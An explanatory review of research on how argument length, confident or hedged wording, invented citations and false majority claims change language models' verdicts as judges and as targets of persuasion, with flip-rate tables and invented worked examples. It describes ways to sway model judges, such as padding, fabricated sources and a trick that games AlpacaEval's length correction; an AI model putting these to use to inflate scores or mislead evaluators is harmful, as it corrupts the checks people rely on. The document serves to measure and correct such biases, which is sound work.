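# How argument length, confident tone and cited authority sway language models

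## What is a persuasion cue, and how is its effect measured?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. People also use them to make judgments, such as grading essays, picking the better of two answers, or telling a user who was wrong in a family quarrel. A model's verdict should depend on the merits of the case, but it can also shift with the length of an argument, the confidence of its wording, or the name attached to it.

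A *persuasion cue* is a feature of a message that can change a judgment without adding a reason. A reason is a consideration that, if true, counts for or against an answer. Suppose a nurse promises to cover a colleague's Saturday shift, but on Friday another hospital offers her better pay for the same hours and she works there instead. Did she do anything wrong? If the colleague had already found someone else, that would be a reason to judge the nurse less harshly, because her broken promise would have left nobody stranded. If someone defending her takes a page to make a point that fits in a line, the extra length adds no reason to judge her differently.

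Expert and majority opinions are harder to classify than padding, because the fact that someone holds a view can be evidence for it. A patient who can't read an X-ray has good reason to believe the radiologist, though philosophers dispute whether moral experts deserve the same trust. A majority's view can also be evidence, at least if its members knew the facts and decided independently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) faced this difficulty in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, where they added single sentences to moral dilemmas from Reddit. One was "Most people I talked to say I overreacted." Another was "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which is partly rhetoric and partly a new fact about the narrator's past. They accept that a model that changes its verdict after such a line may be updating sensibly. An *authority cue* attributes a claim to an expert,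 an institution or a cited source, and a *majority cue* states that most or all of some group believe the claim. Because yielding to either cue may be sensible, both terms describe only a feature of the message and leave open whether yielding is a mistake.

The idea of a persuasion cue comes from psychology. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two routes to persuasion: on the central route people weigh the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on an easy signal, such as the speaker's standing. Which route a person takes depends on motivation and ability, according to Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook chapter. In an experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), people with a personal stake in the issue were swayed mainly by the quality of the arguments, and people without one mainly by the expertise of the source. Length may also act as a signal.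 Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggested that people learn a rule that "length implies strength". They pointed to a study in which people on the peripheral route agreed more with nine arguments than with three, though nine arguments also contain more reasons. In his book *Influence* (1984), the social psychologist Robert Cialdini sorted the tactics of salespeople and fundraisers into six principles: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof, liking, authority and scarcity. Authority and social proof correspond to the authority cue and the majority cue. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the central prediction of the two-route account, but that critics find the account hard to falsify and doubt that the routes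 are separate processes. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in people who considered it carefully, so a message can be strong in their sense without being sound.

### One weak argument, six versions

Here is a defence of the nurse, first in plain form and then with one cue at a time.

| Version | Text |
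|---|---|
| Plain | The nurse did nothing wrong. The other shift paid better, and people are free to take better-paid work. |
| Padded | When one looks at what happened here, the nurse did nothing wrong. The other shift, that is, the one she ended up working, paid better than the first one did, and people are free to take better-paid work, meaning that when work with better pay comes along, they are free to take it. So, looking at what happened, she did nothing wrong. |
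| Assertive | The nurse clearly did nothing wrong. The other shift paid better, and people are obviously free to take better-paid work. There is no doubt about it. |
| Syllogistic | Premise 1: People are free to take better-paid work. Premise 2: The other shift was better-paid work. Conclusion: The nurse did nothing wrong in taking it. |
| Attributed to an ethicist | A professor of medical ethics argues that the nurse did nothing wrong. The other shift paid better, and people are free to take better-paid work. |
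| Attributed to a majority | Most people who hear about this case say that the nurse did nothing wrong. The other shift paid better, and people are free to take better-paid work. |

The argument is weak because people are free to take better-paid work only if they haven't already promised their hours, and the nurse had promised hers. The promise does not appear in any of the six texts. The padded, assertive and syllogistic versions contain no new reason for a reader who found the plain version unconvincing to change their mind.

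Texts like these are *matched versions*, which make the same argument and differ only in the cue under test. Perfect matching is hard. The ethicist version is a few words longer than the plain one, so a careful experimenter would add a control that attributes the argument to someone like a neighbour and compare it with the ethicist version. Rewriting can also add new content. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write their edited dilemmas, and two reviewers checked 100 of them by hand. Both reviewers found the core conflict intact in every case, and 94% passed all five checks. The failures were minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

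Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a stricter contrast in *Reasoning or Rambling?*. They took messages containing a model's written-out reasoning and replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length. In one condition, the filler was random tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The filler contained no information about the question, so any persuasive effect it had could not have come from a reason.

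The instructions around the text also have to match. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemmas the same but asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Two studies that use different prompts may therefore report different effects for the same cue.

### Judges and targets

A *judge model* is a language model used to score texts or choose between them. A researcher can give it the plain and the padded defence of the nurse and ask which argues better. If it consistently picks the padded version across many such pairs, it shows *length bias*, a preference for longer text that the content does not explain.

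A *target model* gives an answer and then receives a message meant to change it. For example, a model might say that the nurse acted wrongly, then receive the version with the ethicist and answer again. Zhao and colleagues call this model the *persuadee* and the sender, which in their case is another language model, the *persuader*.

The judge in this example has no earlier answer to defend, while the target already has one in the conversation. Some experiments fall between these two setups. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva showed a model each version of a dilemma separately and asked who was at fault. This is a judging task, but the model judges a person's conduct rather than the quality of a text.

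### Flip rate, persuasion rate and noise floor

The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after the experimenter adds the cue. It counts changes in any direction. The *persuasion rate* is the share of cases in which the target model adopts the answer the message argues for. Zhao and colleagues define it over a set *S* of cases, where *y*<sub>A</sub> is the answer the message argues for and *ŷ* is the target model's answer after reading it:

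persuasion rate = (number of cases in *S* with *ŷ* = *y*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ (number of cases in *S*)

Every case in *S* starts with the target model holding some other answer. Zhao and colleagues also report how often the model keeps that answer, and how often it switches to a third answer or gives no valid reply. They deliberately define persuasion by outputs alone, because the usual definitions refer to beliefs and attitudes, and they doubt that those carry over to systems without human mental states.

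Persuasion rates can be hard to compare across different kinds of question. On factual questions, Zhao and colleagues kept only cases where the model began with the correct answer, and counted it as persuaded if it switched to a particular wrong one. On matters of opinion, the possible answers were support, neutral and oppose, and a model that began by supporting or opposing a claim counted as persuaded if it moved to neutral, which is a smaller change.

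A cue's effect is the difference between the persuasion rate with the cue and the rate without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the padded defence of the nurse persuades a target model in 38% of trials and the plain defence persuades it in 30%. Padding then accounts for 8 points, and the other 30 come from the argument or from the mere fact of being contradicted.

Verdicts can also change by chance, because language models usually pick each word with some randomness. The *noise floor* is the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is run again. In an invented experiment on 1,000 dilemmas, a judge model reads a plain defence of the accused person, reads the same text again in a second run, and reads an assertive version in a third.

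| Invented figures, 1,000 dilemmas | Plain text, run again | Assertive version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed | 80 (8%) | 100 (10%) |
| Changes towards "did nothing wrong" | 40 | 70 |
| Changes away from it | 40 | 30 |

A careless summary would be that confident wording flips one verdict in ten. But about 80 verdicts would have changed with no cue at all, so the excess is 20 verdicts, or 2 percentage points. Even that may be luck. If one treats the two columns as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

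√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.5 to +4.5 points. Zero lies inside it. (A test that pairs the results dilemma by dilemma would usually be sharper, since the same borderline cases tend to wobble in both runs.)

The lower rows show the direction of the changes. A rerun should not favour either side, and its 80 changes split evenly. The 100 changes under assertive wording split 70 to 30 in favour of acquittal, and a fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads 70 times or more less than once in ten thousand. So in this made-up case the wording shifts the verdicts by a net 4 points towards acquittal, which the flip rate alone would not show. A 50 to 50 split would have meant that assertive wording at most made the verdicts slightly less stable, without persuading the model.

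An 8% noise floor is realistic, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that repeated runs disagreed in 4 to 13% of cases, depending on the model. People have a noise floor too. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge two everyday dilemmas each and then judge them again. Among those who learned nothing about other people's views between the two rounds, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the person changed the verdict or became less confident in it. Among those who saw how a large online community had divided over the case, 15.9% weakened. The effect of seeing that information is the difference between the two rates, 10.6 percentage points.

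### Why moral verdicts are harder to score

If a model changes its answer to 17 times 3 from 51 to 54 after a confident message, anyone can check that the change is an error. If it switches from blaming a nurse to excusing her, no calculation can show which answer was right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that "correctness" is undefined in moral judgment.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that scoring a model's moral answers against a key assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Philosophers disagree about both assumptions. Non-cognitivists, for instance, hold that moral claims, like exclamations, are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if there are no moral facts, benchmarking ethics is impossible.

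That conclusion undermines accuracy scores much more than flip rates. The right verdict on the nurse, if there is one, can't depend on whether her defender used twenty words or sixty. If a model excuses her after the padded version and faults her after the plain one, more often than random variation between reruns would explain, it is responding to something irrelevant, and we can tell this without knowing the right verdict. This reasoning is weaker for the ethicist and the majority, since their views may be evidence. A low flip rate also doesn't by itself show good judgment, because a model that gave the same foolish verdict every time would have a flip rate of zero.

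Researchers can say that a cue made moral answers *worse* only if they have a *benchmark label*, the answer that a dataset's makers count as correct. The label on a moral question reflects someone's judgment, so it matters who chose it.

### ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. The commonsense task is to judge whether a narrator clearly did something wrong. Deontology centres on duties and rules, and the task is to judge whether an excuse releases someone from a request (someone asks you to walk the dog, and you reply that it had a walk half an hour ago) or whether a duty really belongs to a role. The justice part covers when unequal treatment is fair and what people deserve, and the virtue part covers which character traits an action shows. The utilitarianism task is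 to rank scenarios by how pleasant they are. The nurse's case would fit under commonsense or deontology.

Paid online workers wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. For commonsense, deontology and justice, Hendrycks and colleagues kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed. The longer commonsense stories come from Reddit and needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous dilemmas, so the labels are decent evidence of what English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain widely agree on. Annotators in India matched the short commonsense labels 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches.

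Lay annotators can agree widely on a wrong label, and some labels in ETHICS look doubtful. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random examples from each of the dataset's deontology, utilitarianism and virtue parts (*Is ETHICS about ethics?*, 2024). They disagreed with the dataset on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. In the deontology sample, 18% of the examples required no ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer them. Both samples also had examples that lacked context. If a cue moves a model off a doubtful label, the benchmark counts the change as a mistake, even though it may not be one.

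A matching label also gives little evidence of why a model chose it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items and had people and models give both a verdict and its moral ground. They treat the human majority as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Three leading models matched it on 88 to 89% of items, but often gave different reasons. On the deontology items, people named keeping promises more than any other principle (26.9% of mentions), while the models named it far less and cited harm, respect and justice instead. In a case like the nurse's, a model could give the expected label but base it on her rudeness. A message stressing how politely she cancelled might then change the model's verdict, even though she still broke her promise. That last step is conjecture, and a model's stated reasons need not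 be what drives its output, but the label alone could not rule out this possibility.

### r/AmItheAsshole

The other main source of moral questions is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Commenters answer with YTA (you're at fault), NTA (you're not, but the other party is), ESH (everyone is), NAH (nobody is) or INFO (tell us more). The posts are longer and messier than most ETHICS items, and more like the questions people ask chatbots.

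Researchers turn the comments into a label in different ways. Efstathiadis (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, gives each post the verdict of its most popular comment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also uses the top comment, which it calls a proxy for ground truth, and studies 2,000 posts where that comment found the poster at fault. Chen and colleagues take the majority verdict. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, keep the whole spread of opinion across 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas.

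The choice matters most when commenters disagree. A majority rule gives the same label to a post with 55% of verdicts against the poster and a post with 98%. But a model that flips its verdict on the first post moves to another common opinion, while on the second it moves to a view that almost nobody holds. Russo and colleagues found that models match the human split well when consensus is high and badly when it is low. In the most divided cases, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. ETHICS has no such cases in its main test sets, so it tests models on questions where there is the least reason to change an answer.

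The forum's labels show only how its commenters voted. These commenters chose to take part and heard one side of the story, and their verdicts may depend on more than the poster's conduct. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) reports that they fault posters who describe themselves as male more often than those who describe themselves as female. That could reflect prejudice or a difference in what the two groups did, and we can't tell which from the votes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes the general point that scoring a machine on moral dilemmas measures how well it agrees with some set of people on average.

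Language models are also trained on Reddit, so a model may reproduce a thread's verdict from its training data instead of judging the dispute. This could make the model seem less affected by a persuasion cue than it would be in a dispute that was not in its training data. Russo and colleagues therefore had a model retell each post in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with known training data.

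## Which surface features sway language models acting as judges?

Companies that build language models often use another model to judge whether a new version gives better answers than the last one, because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge model reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it scores one answer. For maths and similar questions, the experimenter can also supply a correct solution to check against. GPT-4's pairwise choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. Developers also use judge models' scores to train other models, and some researchers have judge models decide between two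 advocates in a debate.

A judge could agree with people that often and still be biased toward longer answers. If good answers tend to be longer than bad ones, a judge that only counted words could match people's choices fairly often. Researchers therefore compare versions of the same answer that differ in length but not in quality.

In a worked example, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) starts with GPT-4o-mini's answer to a multiple-choice question, which says that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees is in a forest. Variants add a reference, put "citation needed" after each claim, change the length or tone, or attach a line about the answer's popularity, but all of them still say "a forest". For popularity and three other cues, a fixed template adds the extra line and leaves the answer's text unchanged. Changing length, tone or citations requires a language model to rewrite the answer,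 so human raters compared the rewrites with the originals and found no measurable difference in quality.

The order of the two answers needs controlling too. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 picked the same one in only 65% of pairs. To correct for this, they asked in both orders and counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

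### Padding, citations and majorities

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so each point appeared twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three declared a tie when given two identical answers, so the failures weren't just random choices between equal answers. With only 23 answers, the 95% interval around GPT-4's failure rate runs from about 1% to 28%. Repeating a list is also a blatant kind of padding, and a judge that passes this test may still prefer an answer that stretches one short point over a page of prose.

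In experiments for *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that invented citations could disrupt judges' accuracy, as Ye, Wang and colleagues recount in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). Chen and colleagues also described a "beauty bias", which *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) summarises as a preference for visually appealing content regardless of its validity. Good layout can make an answer easier to use, so a judge may be right to give it some credit, but not enough to outweigh a mistake in the content.

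Ye and colleagues used a framework called CALM to test six judge models for twelve biases. The length test used a language model to expand one of the two answers without adding substance. The authority test used it to invent a source, such as a book with an author and page number. In the majority test, the judge's instructions included a statement such as that 90% of people believed one answer was better. The fallacy test checked whether judges overlook bad reasoning that leads to an acceptable result, as in "3.8 has fewer digits, so it's a larger number".

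Their main measure, the robustness rate, equals one minus the flip rate. They also reran the unaltered prompts, and the table subtracts this noise floor from the flip rate:

| Flip rate minus noise floor, in percentage points | Length | Fallacy | Authority | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9.8 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 7.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |
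| GLM-4 | 8.3 | −0.9 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.0 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 19.4 |

The majority cue changed many verdicts in every model, and the exact percentage in the claim made little difference. The judges could spot the cue when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 identified it in 92% of cases, although it had the largest majority effect of the six. The authority results vary more between models. The gaps of 6 or 7 points for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 could be due to chance, because the test used only 150 pairs. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

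The table can't show whether majorities sway judges more than length does, because Ye and colleagues tested the two on different data. They tested length and fallacies on maths and science questions, where one answer was usually clearly better. They tested authority and majorities on pairs from human preference data, where the two answers were closer in quality and a small influence could change the verdict. The fallacy column is also hard to interpret, because a fallacy is a real fault. An unchanged verdict is correct if the fallacy was added to the answer that was already losing, but if it was added to the winning answer, the judge might be right to change its verdict.

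Emotional tone changed more verdicts on the factual questions than any other cue, flipping 30 to 35% of them in five of the six judges. The judges mostly marked emotional answers down. The flips in the length column may also include penalties, since Ye and colleagues found that some judges marked down very long answers while others favored them.

### Assured and hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* studies *epistemic markers*, phrases that show how sure a speaker is. The researchers took the 20 confident phrases and 20 hedges that language models use most often and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers. Human annotators checked that the edited answers read naturally and that the edits hadn't changed whether each answer was correct. In the first of two tests, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and had to say whether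 the candidate was correct. The table shows the accuracy of three of the five judges on candidate answers written by GPT-4.

| Accuracy of the judge (%) | Right answer: plain | assured | hedged | Wrong answer: plain | assured | hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |

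Hedging made Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o more likely to call an answer wrong, whether or not it was. Their accuracy therefore fell on right answers and rose on wrong ones, so an average over both would hide much of the bias. Hedging made GPT-4-turbo slightly less likely to call an answer wrong. The judges had the reference answer and only needed to compare, so they didn't need to treat hedging as evidence of error, as people reasonably do in ordinary life, where those who say they're unsure are wrong more often. Hedging hardly affected people given the same task. Three annotators per version read 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for assured ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. A sample that small could miss a slight bias, but is unlikely to miss one as large as GPT-4o's 19-point drop in accuracy on right answers.

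In the second test, the models chose between a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o picked the right one 93.3% of the time when both were stated plainly and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Most of these judges preferred plain answers to confident ones, and confident answers to hedged ones. Part of the penalty for confidence may have been for clumsy prose, since one of the examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." The result is therefore weaker evidence about a writer who is confident throughout without announcing it.

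The researchers also had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons, but only 22.8% with hedges added to its answers. The researchers worry that such judges punish models for being honest about what they don't know. That is a fair concern, although this experiment is less clear-cut than the others. The judge had no reference to consult, and someone who asks how many milliseconds there are in 5 seconds has some reason to prefer an answer that doesn't express doubt.

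### Reasoning models and newer judges

CALM could test only for biases that its designers had thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for others. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to add a feature known to bias judges, such as extra length. If the judge prefers the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher checks the explanation for signs of other biases. The procedure keeps a candidate bias only if rewriting answers to trigger it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test set. One bias it found was overrating new or unusual information. Across seven fairly small judges, the biases that passed this check raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges had fewer of these biases, with 48 in the smallest model, 27 in the middle one and 19 in the largest.

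Rewritten answers tend to be longer, so Lai and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the errors. On one dataset, a Llama judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 46.4% after rewriting, then fell to 27.9% when they cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. For a Mistral judge, the rates were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the increase remains. But the cut removed 86% of the increase for Llama and 93% for Mistral, which fits the opposite conclusion at least as well. Cutting an answer short also removes whatever its last sentences said, so the check can't establish whether length is the main cause.

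Lai and colleagues then built a harder test, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 did so 20.4% of the time. These rates don't show how often biases mislead judges in normal use, because the test includes only items that another strong model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first. Lai and colleagues generated 6,200 altered items, of which 1,178 remained after this filter and human checks. The altered wrong answers were only 8.4% longer than the originals, so extra length probably explains little of the result.

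Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also be swayed by surface features. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller version built on Llama 3.3, with three ordinary models. A false claim that most people favoured the worse answer cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 73% to 37% on one set of human preference data. On multiple-choice questions about maths, chemistry, history and psychology, the same kind of claim changed average accuracy by no more than 4 points in any subject. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning brought no extra robustness on the preference data. But when each reasoning model is compared with its closest ordinary relative (DeepSeek-V3 for R1, and Llama 3.3 for the smaller version), the reasoning model lost less accuracy in seven of eight comparisons,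 though it often still lost a lot.

False authority had almost the reverse pattern. It did little harm on the preference data but cut average accuracy on the factual questions by 11 to 17 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 3 points in maths, where it had scored 94% without the cue, but 17 in history, where it had scored 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models defer to authority when they lack confidence, which fits these figures. Small changes in the study mean little, however, because GPT-4o's score on a single dataset ranged from 66% to 80% across the four experiments without any cue. This variation may partly explain why authority cues on wrong answers sometimes raised accuracy. GPT-4o's largest gain was from that low of 66% to 80%, a score it reached in another experiment with no cue.

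Reasoning may also introduce its own weakness. DeepSeek's models tended to favour the later of two answers, and did so more when Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between them. They suspect that the models treat earlier text as a draft and later text as the considered conclusion. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that, in tests on 1,000 items, a judge's thinking mode made it more robust to every bias tested, including length and majority bias.

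Instructions can help too, but unevenly. Wang and colleagues tested judges that were shown a false majority opinion. Warning them about popular opinion and other cues raised average accuracy from 47% to 66% on one preference dataset but lowered it from 50% to 48% in chemistry. A more general instruction to check their own reasoning for bias raised chemistry accuracy to 58%.

Judges have improved most clearly since 2023 in resisting crude padding. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues had used. The paper warns that this result comes from one rubric and one measure of length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found much larger effects by padding one answer in each pair. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 in favour of the longer answer and Gemini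 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o (−0.04) was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly preferred the shorter one. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compared judges' choices with people's on long-form answers, also suggests that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 may favour longer answers. Length bias now depends on the judge and the test, whereas in 2023 two of the three judges failed almost every time.

The influence of majority and authority cues shows no comparable decline in the studies from 2024 and 2025. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several biases. The best comparison for the models of late 2026 is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash alongside two older judges. Over twelve bias tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed an average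 of 14.0 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, GPT-4o changed 8.7, and the median 2026 judge changed 9.7. The overall susceptibility of judge models has therefore hardly changed since GPT-4o came out in 2024, although an average over twelve tests could hide one bias shrinking while another grew.

### Correcting scores for length

Researchers can try to remove a judge's known length bias from its scores afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its *win rate*, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo, wins 50% against itself by definition. Prompting it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and prompting it to give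 as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For a model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, they fit

P(judge prefers *m*) = logistic[(θ<sub>m</sub> − θ<sub>b</sub>) + φ · tanh(Δ ÷ *s*) + (ψ<sub>m</sub> − ψ<sub>b</sub>) · γ<sub>x</sub>]

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), turns any number *z* into a probability. The first term is the general difference in quality between the models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects this comparison. The tanh function flattens out, so increasing an already large difference in length adds little. The third term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the equation,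 Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality and instruction terms add up to 0 and the length term is 0.6. The equation then predicts a win rate of about 65%, since logistic(0.6) ≈ 0.65. Removing the length term lowers the prediction to 50%, so under this correction, the whole advantage is due to length.

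With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for short or detailed answers. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but human voters may also favour long answers, and Dubois and colleagues accept that the Arena probably has biases.

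The equation does not distinguish padding from substance. If a model's longer medical answers win because they mention a dangerous drug interaction that the shorter ones leave out, the length term can absorb the effect of that information, and the correction then removes it along with any credit for padding. In some of the pairs in *Judging the Judges*, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and each of the five judges preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100% of cases. Those preferences were correct, but a score that assumed equal length could have taken away some of the credit the complete answers deserved.

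The length correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This nearly useless set had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%, but the basic correction raised it to 25.9% because it counted the losses as an effect of short length. Adding a penalty on large length effects only brought the rate down to 12.2%.

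φ is also hard to estimate when a model always writes at about the same length relative to the baseline. The estimate depends on whether the model wins more often when its answer is relatively long than when it is relatively short. If all its answers are long, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and proposes prompting such a model for some shorter or longer answers.

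## Does a longer argument persuade a model more?

Many judge models favour long answers. Whether a longer argument should change a target model's answer depends on what the extra words contain. They may give more reasons, add detail to a reason, repeat a point, or do none of these. The table shows a sentence of each kind that could extend the plain defence of the nurse ("The other shift paid better, and people are free to take better-paid work").

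| Kind of addition | Example |
|---|---|
| More reasons | By Friday evening, the colleague had found someone else for the shift. |
| More detail | The other shift paid three times as much. |
| Repetition | She did nothing wrong. To repeat, she did nothing wrong. |
| Padding | There is a lot that one could say about a case like this. |

The new reason makes the broken promise less serious, and the detail about pay slightly strengthens a reason that the defence already gave. The repetition and the padding add no support. Reasons and details don't always help, since a reason can be bad and a detail can be false or irrelevant.

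### Replacing reasoning with filler

The most detailed experiments on length are in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, which Zhao and colleagues first published in 2025 as *Disagreements in Reasoning* and later revised. Their factual questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge. The correct answer was always option A, and the persuader was always told to assume that option D was true, explain why it made sense and try to convince others. The target model saw this argument as another participant's message and replied with a single letter. For matters of opinion, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 debatable claims.

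Persuasion rates mostly rose when the persuader could write longer messages, especially on factual questions. But a persuader with more room can add reasons and examples as well as filler, so this doesn't show that length itself persuades. The same study found that, on factual questions, messages from reasoning models persuaded about 21 percentage points more often when they included the model's written-out reasoning. Including the reasoning also made the messages much longer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

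Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the persuader's message and replaced the reasoning that came with it. They did this only on MMLU and with only one pair of small models, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

| Added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Padding tokens | 62.3 |
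| Random tokens | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Another model's reasoning | 32.4 |

Padding tokens are blanks that bring short texts up to a standard length. The padding, the random tokens and the repeated conclusion each had the same number of tokens as the reasoning they replaced.

The persuader's reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 19.5 points, and padding of the same length raised it by 16.0. Length may not account for four-fifths of the reasoning's effect, though, because the effects of length and content may not simply add together. A model that has to defend a wrong answer may express doubts while it reasons. Some passages would then persuade the target model while others dissuaded it, and these effects could nearly cancel out.

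Content clearly matters too, because another model's reasoning brought the rate 13.9 points below the rate for no reasoning at all. Zhao and colleagues conclude that poor or conflicting reasoning makes a message less persuasive. But the replacement reasoning came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model working on the same question, and may often have correctly rejected D. If so, Qwen was right to follow it. Sorting Gemini's texts by the answer they favoured would help to decide between these explanations.

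In a second set of tests, Zhao and colleagues fixed the amount of filler:

| Persuasion rate (%) by number of tokens added | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding tokens | 47.0 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
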